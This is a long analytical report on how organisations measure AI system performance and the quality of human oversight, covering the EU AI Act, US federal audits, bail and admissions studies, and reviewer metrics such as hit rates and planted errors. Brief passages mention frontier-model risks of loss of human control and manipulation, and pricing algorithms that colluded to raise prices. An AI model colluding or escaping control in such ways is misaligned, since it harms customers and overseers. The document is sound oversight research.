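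A good record is also less reassuring for an AI system than for an employee because, as Zhang and Esposito point out, a supplier can change a model without changing its name. The insurer's confidence should therefore depend on tests of the current version.

Appraisal also works partly by motivating people who want a promotion or fear losing their jobs. Yu and colleagues provide no evidence that the prospect of removal makes an agent work better. If an improvement plan helps an agent, it probably does so by changing its notes, tasks and supervision. Engineers can make those changes without waiting for three bad reviews.

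An overseer can run experiments on an AI system that would be impossible with a person. She can give it the same claim 100 times, try a correction on a copy, or bring back last month's version for comparison. In review meetings, the insurer's reviewers should ask for such experiments whenever the cause of a fault is in doubt.

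## What the law requires and what auditors have found

The insurer chose its own measures, sample sizes and review dates. Laws and official guidance on AI mostly let overseers make such choices but require them to follow a procedure in doing so. Government auditors have started to check whether agencies follow these procedures, which is easier than checking whether the AI systems perform well.

### What the EU AI Act asks people to measure

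The main duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems, which are safety components of certain regulated products and systems intended for a use listed in an annex to the Act. The listed uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. The duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

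A system that settles claims for phones and luggage would probably not count as high-risk, because the annex's entry on insurance covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. The duties for high-risk systems are still useful to compare with the insurer's one-page specification.

Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". In the instructions for use, the provider must also state the level of accuracy and the metric used to measure it. The article gives no formula or minimum figure.

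Suppose a company sells a system that looks for fraud in benefit claims, and 2% of claims are fraudulent. A version that never flags a claim would be 98% accurate. A regulator could object that this level of accuracy is not "appropriate", but a buyer who saw only the declared figure would not notice the problem. To notice it, the buyer would also need the false positive and false negative rates, which Article 15 allows the provider to declare but does not specifically require.

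The provider's choice of metric also affects the organisation that deploys the system. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell the provider about risks they discover. If these rules applied to the insurer and its supplier declared 97% accuracy per answer, the insurer could monitor that figure and never count wrongful denials. Gardhouse and colleagues are concerned that the Act requires so little of deployers, who choose an AI agent's tools and permissions and so may have the most control over how it performs.

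Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, avoid relying on them too much, override them and stop them. It does not specify what share of errors those people should catch.

Article 72 requires providers to have a plan for collecting and analysing data on a system's performance after they sell it. The article sets no sample size, and a provider might try to rely mainly on complaints. But successful appeals reveal only one in seven of the insurer's errors.

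### The argument that accuracy is a poor stand-in for performance

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 15 deals with performance only through the proxies of accuracy, consistency and robustness. These work well for an image-recognition system, because a tester can compare its answers with labelled pictures. They work less well for an agent that allocates limited housing assistance, because it has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and no single allocation is clearly correct. Consistency does not solve the problem, because testers usually measure it as variation in accuracy or robustness over time.

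Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness the most suitable of the three, because testing whether behaviour stays stable as conditions change doesn't require a fixed correct answer. But Article 15 treats robustness mainly as resistance to technical faults, to be achieved through backups and fail-safes. An agent can do harm without any such fault. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research on pricing algorithms at German petrol stations that colluded to raise margins.

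Article 9 is more flexible because it requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life. But it covers only risks they can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information.

The criticism of accuracy is fair, but performance in the housing example can still be measured. An overseer can count clear mistakes, such as offers to households that do not qualify or different priorities for two households in the same circumstances. She can also check how many of the households that received help still have a home a year later. A housing agency could agree on all three measures in advance.

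The example also supports choosing measures separately for each use. If lawmakers required every high-risk system to be 95% accurate, an automatic braking system that failed one time in 20 would pass, but a credit model that predicted defaults better than any loan officer might fail, because nobody can predict defaults that well.

The drawback is that the company choosing the measure may also be selling the system. A law could limit this without setting a target, for example by requiring providers to report each kind of error separately and state the denominator for each error rate. Technical standards written under the Act could add such details, but Gardhouse and colleagues worry that industry's involvement in writing them could weaken the constraints on agents.

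### US rules, including some that name a measure

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. Its strictest rules concern "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's access to housing, credit, jobs or government services. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt minimum practices.

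These practices include testing a system before use, monitoring it afterwards, and writing an impact assessment. According to ExecutiveGov, the assessment must cover the system's purpose, data quality and potential impacts, and federal agencies must safely stop using any AI function that falls short of the requirements. The insurer's specification also sets a condition for taking action, but that condition is wrongful denials above 6% rather than a failure to follow the practices.

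Other US rules are more specific about measurement. The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 requires the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to develop metrics and benchmarks for its chat services, according to *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS.

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. Each tool needs a yearly audit by an independent auditor, who calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group:

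impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio. The ratio does not measure whether the tool picks suitable people, since a tool that chose applicants by lottery would score close to 1 for every large group.

Banks have a longer history of checking models against results. In 2011, US bank supervisors issued guidance (SR 11-7) asking banks to compare a model's outputs with what actually happened. The supervisors let each bank choose its own tests and decide how much error was acceptable.

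| Rule | Measure | Threshold | Main procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy; the provider chooses the metric | "Appropriate"; no figure | State the level and metric in the instructions |
| AI Act, Article 14 | None | None | Design the system so that people can override and stop it |
| AI Act, Article 26 | None of its own | None | Monitor the system and keep its logs |
| AI Act, Article 72 | The provider chooses | None | Collect and analyse data on performance after sale |
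| M-25-21 | The agency chooses | The agency chooses | Assess impacts, test and monitor |
| Taxpayer First Act | The IRS must develop metrics | The IRS must develop benchmarks | Measure the performance of chat services |
| Local Law 144 | Impact ratio | None | Yearly independent audit |
| SR 11-7 (2011) | The bank chooses | The bank chooses | Compare outputs with outcomes |

### Missing records at the IRS

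In September 2026, TIGTA reported on five high-impact AI systems that help the IRS decide which cases to work on. Two had no documented impact assessment, according to ExecutiveGov. The IRS had assessed the other three under guidance older than M-25-21. It had testing records for only one of the five.

The five systems are not a random sample. They have a similar purpose and all draw on the same data warehouse, so the results may not apply to the rest of the IRS's inventory, which listed 225 uses of AI in December 2025.

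The audit also does not show that the five systems perform badly. IRS staff told the auditors that they had checked the data and considered it fit for use. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* quotes TIGTA's warning that the lack of written procedures "may result in inaccurate, biased, or unreliable AI outputs", but neither news account mentions a measured error rate.

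Missing records still matter because nobody else can confirm that an unrecorded test took place, repeat it or use its result as a baseline. Suppose a technician at the insurer remembers that the system "did fine" on old claims in March but kept no list of the claims or the results. An analyst who finds a 7% error rate in June then cannot tell whether performance has fallen.

ExecutiveGov reports that the data warehouse's own web page advises users not to rely on its data in place of the source systems for operational decisions, which raises a more direct concern about quality. The IRS could find out how much this matters by comparing the warehouse's data with the source records for a random sample of returns.

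An earlier TIGTA audit came closer to measuring performance. It examined AI models that help the IRS select tax returns for examination. The IRS had trained these models on current returns instead of past examination results. Accounting Today reports that TIGTA wanted the agency to use those results, where available, to monitor and improve the models. According to the blog Don't Mess With Taxes, TIGTA also said a high percentage of the examinations prompted by the IRS's selection models ended with no change to the tax owed.

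Suppose a model selects 1,000 returns and examiners change nothing in 400 of them. The no-change rate of 40% measures wasted work, and the IRS could compare it with the rate for returns that staff selected. Because of selective labels, the IRS could not tell how many incorrect returns the model missed unless examiners also checked a random sample of the returns it did not select.

The IRS agreed with TIGTA's September recommendations. It said it had introduced standard data quality checks in July, and promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November 2026, seven months after the memorandum's deadline. Finishing the assessments would fill the gap in the records, but a reader would still need figures such as no-change rates to judge whether the systems work.

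The IRS's AI policy calls for independent reviews of all high-impact uses. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the IRS's AI inventory left out some uses and did not always identify how the tools would benefit the agency. Reviewers may therefore lack a standard for judging some systems.

### Missed deadlines at the Department of Agriculture

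The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) met four of the seven requirements that its inspector general checked in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026). It had appointed a chief AI officer, written compliance plans, and published a strategy and its yearly inventory. It had not updated its policies, written a policy on generative AI, or put in place the minimum practices for high-impact AI.

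The inspectors finished their fieldwork in March 2026, before the 3 April deadline for the minimum practices. They discussed the results with officials on 23 April and recorded the requirement as unmet in their 12 May report.

The department had 82 AI uses in operation. The inspectors picked eight whose descriptions suggested they could be high-impact, and found that the department's information office had not carried out or documented the required reviews to determine whether they were. Because the inspectors chose likely cases, the sample cannot be used to estimate how many of the 82 are high-impact.

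The minimum practices apply only to high-impact systems, so until someone classifies a system, nobody knows whether it needs an impact assessment. The AI Act has a similar weakness, since a provider might try to avoid the high-risk rules by describing a system's purpose narrowly. Draft guidelines from the European Commission would limit this for general-purpose systems. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough to avoid those rules if the provider's other materials showed that high-risk uses were feasible and foreseeable.

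The inspectors also found that 73 of the 82 uses in the inventory (89%) had started without an authorisation to operate, a senior official's formal decision to accept a system's security risks. Without an authorisation, management has no assurance that security controls are in place. The figure does not show whether attackers had broken into any of the systems or whether the systems gave wrong answers. The inspectors could not confirm that the inventory was complete, because the department relied on staff to report their own uses once a year.

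The department agreed to all four recommendations. It set completion dates of 30 June 2026 for an AI checklist for IT purchases, 30 September for a rule requiring impact assessments, and 31 December for reviewing its policies and authorisation process. To close the recommendations, it has to provide documents such as the checklist and the new rule, but it does not have to measure how well any system performs.

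### A chat service with unreliable figures

TIGTA's June audit covered an IRS chat service for people who owe tax or have not filed a return. The audit only partly concerns AI, because the chatbot gives preprogrammed replies and then passes some users to staff. The IRS began live chat as a pilot in 2017, added the chatbot in 2021 and made live chat permanent in June 2025. TIGTA found that the agency had expanded the service without performance measures for either live chat or the chatbot, despite the 2019 law.

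The IRS collected chat statistics, but some could not have been correct. One record showed a staff member handling 603 chats at once, although the software allows only three. IRS technicians thought staff might be leaving finished chats open, which would inflate the figure.

The records for 2023 and 2024 also contained 635,684 codes for how a chat ended but only 613,056 chats. TIGTA found that staff had given some chats several codes and others none. These mistakes partly cancel out, so the difference of 22,628 understates the number of faulty records.

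Using the same records, TIGTA calculated that 54% of live chats went unresolved, including those that users abandoned before reaching a staff member. The IRS leaves abandoned chats out of its analysis:

| | Including abandoned chats | Excluding abandoned chats |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 290,181 | 290,181 |
| Total | 635,684 | 498,846 |
| Share resolved | 46% | 58% |

The faults in the data make both percentages unreliable. "Resolved" also overstates the outcome of some chats, because it includes those in which staff referred the taxpayer to another part of the IRS.

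The audit contains some direct evidence of poor performance. TIGTA identified 29 chatbot responses that gave too little information and 44 keywords or questions that the chatbot did not recognise. The IRS began to correct these faults after TIGTA pointed them out. The counts do not measure how often taxpayers encountered them.

FedScoop reported that the same audit found the IRS provided good service through live chat. The auditors read chat transcripts for 40 staff members, which is enough to judge whether those conversations went well. But the IRS's statistics are too unreliable to show how common good conversations are.

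### Outside review of AI developers

The companies that develop the most capable models have separate duties under the AI Act, because many other systems depend on those models. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. Gardhouse and colleagues describe four risks that every developer of such a model must assess under the code:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
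- loss of human control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Independent evaluators take part in the assessment. They must test what a model can do when it can use tools and pursue a goal over time, as well as how it answers single questions. The developer then compares the results with risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, and adds a safety margin for uncertainty. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must restrict the model or hold it back until further safeguards reduce the risk.

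This procedure ties results to actions more firmly than Article 15 does, but it measures dangerous capabilities rather than everyday performance. Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that external evaluations can overlook gradual misuse because they happen only at set intervals.

Developers must also give companies that build on their models enough information for a "good understanding" of what the models can and cannot do. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this duty too vague, because a developer could mention only general limitations and the Act gives these companies few ways to demand more. The insurer could instead use the supply contract to require, for example, notice before each model change and the error rates from the developer's tests on similar documents.

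## When overseers have no agreed measures

Suppose the insurer had never written its one-page specification, and the claims director asked colleagues to rate the AI system from 1 to 5. The finance manager, who sees the savings in staff time, gives it a 5, but the head of complaints, who talks to angry customers all day, gives it a 2. If a stricter colleague replaces the finance manager, the average rating falls even though the system decides claims as before.

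### Ratings that reflect the rater

Research on staff appraisal suggests how much ratings can depend on the rater. *Understanding the Latent Structure of Job Performance Ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) analysed two sets of ratings covering about 4,500 managers. Each manager received ratings from two bosses, two peers and two subordinates, and also rated themselves. Individual raters' habits explained 62% of the variation in one set and 53% in the other, while the managers' performance explained 21% and 25%.

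Asking more people helps if their errors are unrelated. With 21% of the variation due to performance and 79% due to everything else, averaging four such raters would raise the share due to performance to 21 / (21 + 79/4), or about half. But if all four work in finance, they may share a blind spot that averaging will not remove.

The raters in this research had a form that named three aspects of performance, but each rater still had to decide what deserved a 4, so headings on a form are not enough to make ratings comparable. The same problem applies to AI systems, though the exact percentages may not. At the recruitment firm micro1, one reviewer graded the same batches of AI-run interviews much more strictly than another.

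### Rejecting a system after seeing it err

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when it forecast better than the human alternative. Participants had seen a series of forecasts, so the study does not show that a single mistake has this effect.

People who have not seen a model fail often view it favorably. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) let participants choose between advice from a statistical model and advice from another person. They told participants that the two sources were equally accurate and that both made mistakes. Participants who could not change the advice still chose the model 66% of the time.

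A few visible mistakes are poor evidence for comparing two ways of deciding claims. The insurer's staff got 8% of claims wrong, and the AI system gets 7% wrong. If the claims director reads 50 decisions from each, her chance of finding at least one mistake is 98% for the staff and 97% for the system. If she rejects the system because she found a mistake, by the same standard she would have had to reject the staff too.

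One mistake can still justify stopping a system if it is serious enough, such as a leak of a customer's medical details.

### Approving by routine

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and approve almost everything. RisCanvi predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, and staff see its assessment before confirming or changing it. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, staff agree with the system 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are correct. The paper suggests that this arrangement encourages agreement because staff don't have to state their own judgement before seeing the system's.

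An overseer can interpret reviewers' agreement rate only if it also knows the system's error rate. A high agreement rate does not by itself prove that reviewers are careless. The insurer's system makes 70 errors in every 1,000 decisions, so a perfect reviewer would agree with 93% of its decisions. A reviewer who agreed with 96.8% would change only 32 decisions in every 1,000, so at least 38 of the 70 errors would get through.

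The number of requests from AI agents adds to the problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve because an agent repeatedly asks for permission. They connect it to an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge identified in 1983: as a system takes over more of the work, its operators lose the practice and awareness they need when it fails.

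Agreeing may also protect the reviewer from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared bail decisions that judges made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks this may be because a judge who follows a recommendation is less exposed to blame if the defendant later causes trouble. A handler at the insurer may similarly feel safer confirming a wrongful denial than overturning a correct one.

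Some professionals are much harder to sway. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Two equally accurate models placed over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, and the researchers randomly chose which model's score an admissions officer saw. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers may have found it easier to think for themselves because they saw a score rather than a proposed decision to confirm. The experiment does not show whether they chose well, because there is no agreed correct answer in admissions.

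### Believing that a system helps

Impressions can be wrong even about how long work takes. In 2025, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on open-source software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

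This is weak evidence about whether today's tools save time, because the programmers used models from early 2025. METR's follow-up in February 2026 estimated that returning participants were 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. For new participants, the estimate was 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

METR considered these new estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they did not want to do without it, which may well have been the tasks where AI helped most. METR thought AI was probably now speeding programmers up.

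The 2025 trial still shows that satisfied users can be wrong about the direction of an effect. The insurer's handlers might believe that an AI summary of each claim saves them five minutes, when checking the summary takes them seven. The claims director could test this by switching the summaries on for a random half of claims and recording how long each claim takes.

### The bail judges who overrode an algorithm

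*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides unusually detailed evidence on whether overrides improve decisions. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges, using data from bail hearings in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020.

Before each hearing, the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear in court and one for being arrested again. The report also recommended release or detention and included some facts that the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless and a detailed description of the charges. Judges generally based their decisions on this report, and the hearings usually lasted less than five minutes.

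The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. The law permitted them only one aim, which was to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

A simple comparison of misconduct rates would be unfair, because a judge might override the algorithm only because she prefers to release more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

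effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

If a judge releases 84% of defendants, the algorithm in the comparison would release the 84% with the lowest risk scores. But the judge will have detained some of those people, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released, which is the selective labels problem again.

The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants on average. Angelova and colleagues use this to estimate the missing outcomes:

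1. Choose a risk score and take all the defendants at or below it.
2. For each judge, plot the share of these defendants she released against the misconduct rate among those she released.
3. Draw a straight line through the judges' points and extend it to a release rate of 100%.

The end of the line estimates the misconduct rate if judges had released everyone in that group. For the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, the estimate was 13.8%. Repeating the steps for other risk scores gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate. If a judge released the same share of defendants as the algorithm recommended and 17% of those she released misbehaved, her discretion would have raised the misconduct rate by 3.2 percentage points.

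On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 points. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90–10 split in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% misbehaved. If judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have misbehaved. Since judges released 83% of defendants, this implies that only about 9% of those they detained would have misbehaved, although that estimate is imprecise.

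### How far to trust the bail result

The estimated share for random choice is imprecise. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 97%. The estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm has a standard error of 6 points. The data are also too noisy to grade most judges individually.

The result depends heavily on how researchers fill in the missing outcomes. If detained defendants might all have behaved well or all have misbehaved, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The straight lines narrow this range, and they seem reasonable because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the lines do not have to extend far. A more cautious version, which extends each line only as far as the most lenient judge, still puts the share at at least 87%.

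The judges may also have been pursuing different aims, so Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis counting only missed court dates, only new arrests, and only new violent arrests, and then weighting each kind of misconduct by its social cost. The results were similar. The better judges were also fairer on average, in that they treated white and non-white defendants of equal risk more alike.

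Override rates would have helped an overseer little in identifying the skilled judges, who overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and for similar defendants. Experience, gender, party and a law degree did not predict skill. Former police officers were less likely to be in the skilled group, but that could be partly chance, since the comparison covered many characteristics and only 62 judges.

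The skilled judges seem to have differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey that 28 judges answered, the skilled ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also overreacted to shocking events. After they heard a case in which somebody on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for later, unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the skilled judges' rate barely changed.

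The study shows that people with the authority to override a system can make its results worse for years without anyone noticing. It covers one city and a simple algorithm that adds up points, so it does not show that nine in ten claims handlers would do worse than an AI system.

### Intervening in the wrong cases

An overseer might accept some harmful overrides if reviewers at least caught the worst mistakes. Sele and Chugunova tested whether they do with 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, who predicted how US high-school students had ranked in a mathematics test. Each participant saw a short profile of the student and a recommended prediction, which 184 participants could adjust and 108 had to accept.

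Those who could adjust the recommendation did so 63% of the time. Their final predictions missed the student's true rank by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for those who had to accept the recommendation. They were also more confident in their predictions.

Sele and Chugunova then looked at the least accurate quarter of recommendations, which were off by at least 26 percentiles. Participants adjusted 60% of these, compared with 64% of the others. When they adjusted the least accurate ones, they changed them by less, 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3 for the others.

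The differences are small and may have a fairly innocent explanation. A prediction is often far off because the student is unusual in a way the profile does not show. Participants saw only the information the model used, so they had little chance of spotting such cases. The experiment therefore gives good reason not to expect a handler who rereads the same claim file to find the system's worst errors. It is weaker evidence about a handler who can telephone the customer.

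### The argument that human oversight gives false assurance

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement. Others require that a person be able to override the algorithm. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight, in which that person also understands the algorithm and avoids relying on it too much.

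Green argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. They tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases, and explanations of an output can make them trust the algorithm more even when it is wrong. Reviewers can also greatly overestimate a system's accuracy. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate.

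Green adds that weak oversight can be worse than none, because it makes a flawed system seem safe enough to adopt. It also moves the blame from the officials who chose the system to the front-line worker who failed to correct it. He says an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent overrides. He wants agencies to show evidence that their proposed human oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

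This criticism concerns a person who reviews each decision as the system makes it. It does not apply in the same way to a claims director who counts errors in a random sample and can switch the system off. Green's proposal depends on such measurement, since an agency can't show that its reviewers catch errors without checking how many they catch.

Green may go too far in treating poor review as almost inevitable. He acknowledges an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Given his argument, the insurer should treat "a handler checks the denials" as a claim about performance and test it as it would any other.

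### When reviewers know something the system does not

The case for discretion is strongest where reviewers have information of their own. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied a randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advisers used an algorithm's warnings and regular meetings to help students stay on course. About half of the 1,037 students in the trial received this advising, and after six years their graduation rate was 7% higher.

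The advisers logged 5,269 meetings and chose from 20 kinds of intervention, such as correcting a student's timetable or suggesting career counselling. Schechtman and colleagues tested whether, among students who looked alike in the data available to an algorithm, the choice of intervention was related to how they later fared. If it was, the advisers may have been acting on information missing from that data. Five kinds of intervention passed this test, and the researchers estimate that about two in three interventions were "plausibly" targeted in this way. The advisers' notes mention money troubles, personal circumstances and career plans.

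Schechtman and colleagues explain the test's limits. Expert targeting requires passing the test, but passing does not prove expert targeting, because the intervention itself may have changed the student's results. Running 20 tests at the usual 5% level would also produce about one positive result by chance. Of the 11 institutions in the wider trial, only Georgia State showed significant benefits, so advisers with discretion do not reliably produce them.

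Other field studies also suggest that human judgement can improve on an algorithm's decisions. According to Lee, Alvero and colleagues, one study of the Allegheny County system found that staff were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. Another found that their judgement narrowed the gap between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation from 20% to 9%. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomised whether managers or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts at a Peruvian environmental enforcement agency. The algorithm's assignments reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points, perhaps because managers know which analysts suit which cases.

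The insurer can use this to decide which claims to send to people. A handler who can ring the repair shop, or ask a customer about a blurred receipt, may well improve on the system's decision. The insurer should expect less improvement from a handler who sees only the file the system has already read.

### Whether missing measures caused the poor judgement

Most of the evidence shows that people used their discretion badly, but it doesn't show that agreed measures would have prevented these mistakes. In two of the main studies, the reviewers already had a clear goal.

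| Study | What reviewers had | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bail judges | A single goal set by law | 90% did worse than the algorithm |
| Predictions of test ranks | A stated goal and payment for accuracy, but no feedback | Adjustments made predictions slightly worse |
| Bail judges before elections | The same legal goal and more public scrutiny | More detention, little change in misconduct |
| Analysts in Peru | A suggested completion date for some cases | About 4 percentage points more cases completed on time |

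Sele and Chugunova's participants could earn 15 Swiss francs for a prediction within five percentiles of the truth, and less as the error grew. They knew what counted as success and had a reason to pursue it, but they still made the predictions worse, so a defined goal is not enough to ensure that oversight improves accuracy.

Pressure does not seem to be enough to improve oversight. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their old habits. Training also has a mixed record. Green cites research in which people continued to defer to automated systems even after training and explicit instructions to verify them.

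The Peruvian experiment is more encouraging because Ferreira and Cermeño León randomised the suggested dates separately from the assignment of cases, and a specific target for each case changed what people did. But finishing on time is easier than judging correctly. It is also easier to verify, since an analyst can see whether she has met a deadline, while a claims handler learns whether her override was right only if someone checks.

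None of the four studies gave a randomly chosen group of reviewers a record of how their overrides had turned out. Angelova and colleagues suggest that judges might benefit from regular feedback about released defendants who went on to misbehave, but they did not test this. It is plausible but unproven that better measures would produce better overrides.

A group of insurers could run a trial with 80 claims handlers to test whether feedback helps them override AI decisions correctly. Twenty would get written criteria for overriding, 20 a monthly report on their own overrides, 20 both, and 20 neither. After six months, all 80 would review the same set of old decisions, whose correct answers the insurers already know. If the handlers who received reports caught more errors than those who didn't, without overturning more correct decisions, the insurers would have good evidence that feedback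 works.

The bail study does support the more modest claim that an agreed measure can show which judges improve on an algorithm. The law defined misconduct and the courts recorded it, so researchers could discover that a few judges improved on the algorithm while most did not. Without that measure, a court could not have told the two groups apart, since they overrode the algorithm equally often.

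### Measuring the reviewers

Suppose two of the insurer's handlers, Ana and Ben, each review 1,000 of the AI system's decisions, of which 70 are wrong. Each of them overrides 50. An override corrects a wrong decision but spoils a correct one:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions overridden | 50 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 45 | 4 |
| Correct decisions overturned | 5 | 46 |
| Errors missed | 25 | 66 |
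| Wrong decisions after review | 30 | 112 |

Ana cuts the number of wrong decisions from 70 to 30, while Ben raises it to 112. Both have an override rate of 5%, so a manager who looked only at that rate would think they were performing equally well.

Two other rates show the difference:

hit rate = errors caught / all errors

false-alarm rate = correct decisions overturned / all correct decisions

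Ana's hit rate is 45 / 70 = 64% and her false-alarm rate is 5 / 930 = 0.5%. Ben's rates are 6% and 5%, almost equal, as they would be if he picked decisions to override at random.

When most decisions are already correct, a reviewer needs to be much better than random to be useful. There are 930 correct decisions for every 70 wrong ones, so review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer overturns wrong decisions at more than 930 / 70, or about 13, times the rate at which they overturn correct ones. A reviewer who catches half of all errors but overturns 5% of correct decisions would fix 35 errors and create about 47.

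The costs of errors can change this conclusion. Suppose a handler reviews only denials. Overturning a wrongful denial saves the insurer 400, and overturning a correct one costs it 150. If only 40% of her overrides are right, 100 overrides will fix 40 errors and create 60, but the insurer still saves 40 × 400 − 60 × 150 = 7,000. Her overrides save money overall if more than about 27% of them (150 / 550) are right. As with the judges, an overseer has to separate how readily people override from how well they choose which decisions to override. Handlers should therefore know what each kind of error costs before anyone compares their overrides.

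To calculate the rates, someone has to establish the correct answers. A senior handler could regrade all 50 of Ana's overrides and a random 190 of the 950 decisions she left alone, without knowing what Ana or the system decided. If five of the 190 are wrong, Ana probably missed about 25 errors in total, because each sampled decision represents five. The regrading would take 80 hours for each handler reviewed. The estimate of wrong decisions would have a margin of about 20 either way for Ana and about 30 for Ben, which is small enough to distinguish 30 wrong decisions from 112.

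Regrading only the overrides would take 17 hours and quickly reveal Ben's poor judgment, since 46 of his 50 overrides were mistakes. But a handler who overrode one obvious error and approved the other 69 would look accurate.

### Planted errors

A less demanding method is to insert decisions known to be wrong into the handlers' queue and count how many they catch. Mitchell and colleagues call these "canaries" and suggest that a missed one could prompt a break, a change of task or retraining. Their position paper draws on earlier research into automation, and they do not test the full proposal on people who oversee agents.

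Suppose the insurer plants 20 errors a month in Ana's queue and she catches 16. Her catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. After a year at the same rate, the margin would be about five points. The insurer can track a team of handlers monthly this way, but it should not judge one handler on a single month.

Planted errors don't measure false alarms, because a handler who overrode every decision would catch all 20. The insurer should also plant some decisions it knows are correct, preferably difficult ones, and count how many the handler overturns.

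The planted errors also need to resemble real ones. Errors that technicians invent may be too obvious, and will include only the faults that somebody has thought of. Errors that handlers found in earlier random samples are a better source. The insurer can then compare the catch rate with the hit rate from regrading. If Ana catches 80% of planted errors but only 64% of real ones, the planted ones are probably too easy.

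Handlers may also behave differently if they know or guess that they are being tested. Planting 20 errors in 1,000 decisions raises the total from 70 to 90, and people may look harder when there are more errors to find. Software must also intercept each planted decision after the handler has dealt with it, so that no customer receives a false refusal.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the results to evaluate staff. The insurer can reduce the harm by telling handlers that it plants errors and agreeing in advance how it will use the results. It should also check whether its own targets cause handlers to miss errors. A handler who has to clear 40 claims a day may not have time to read the files.

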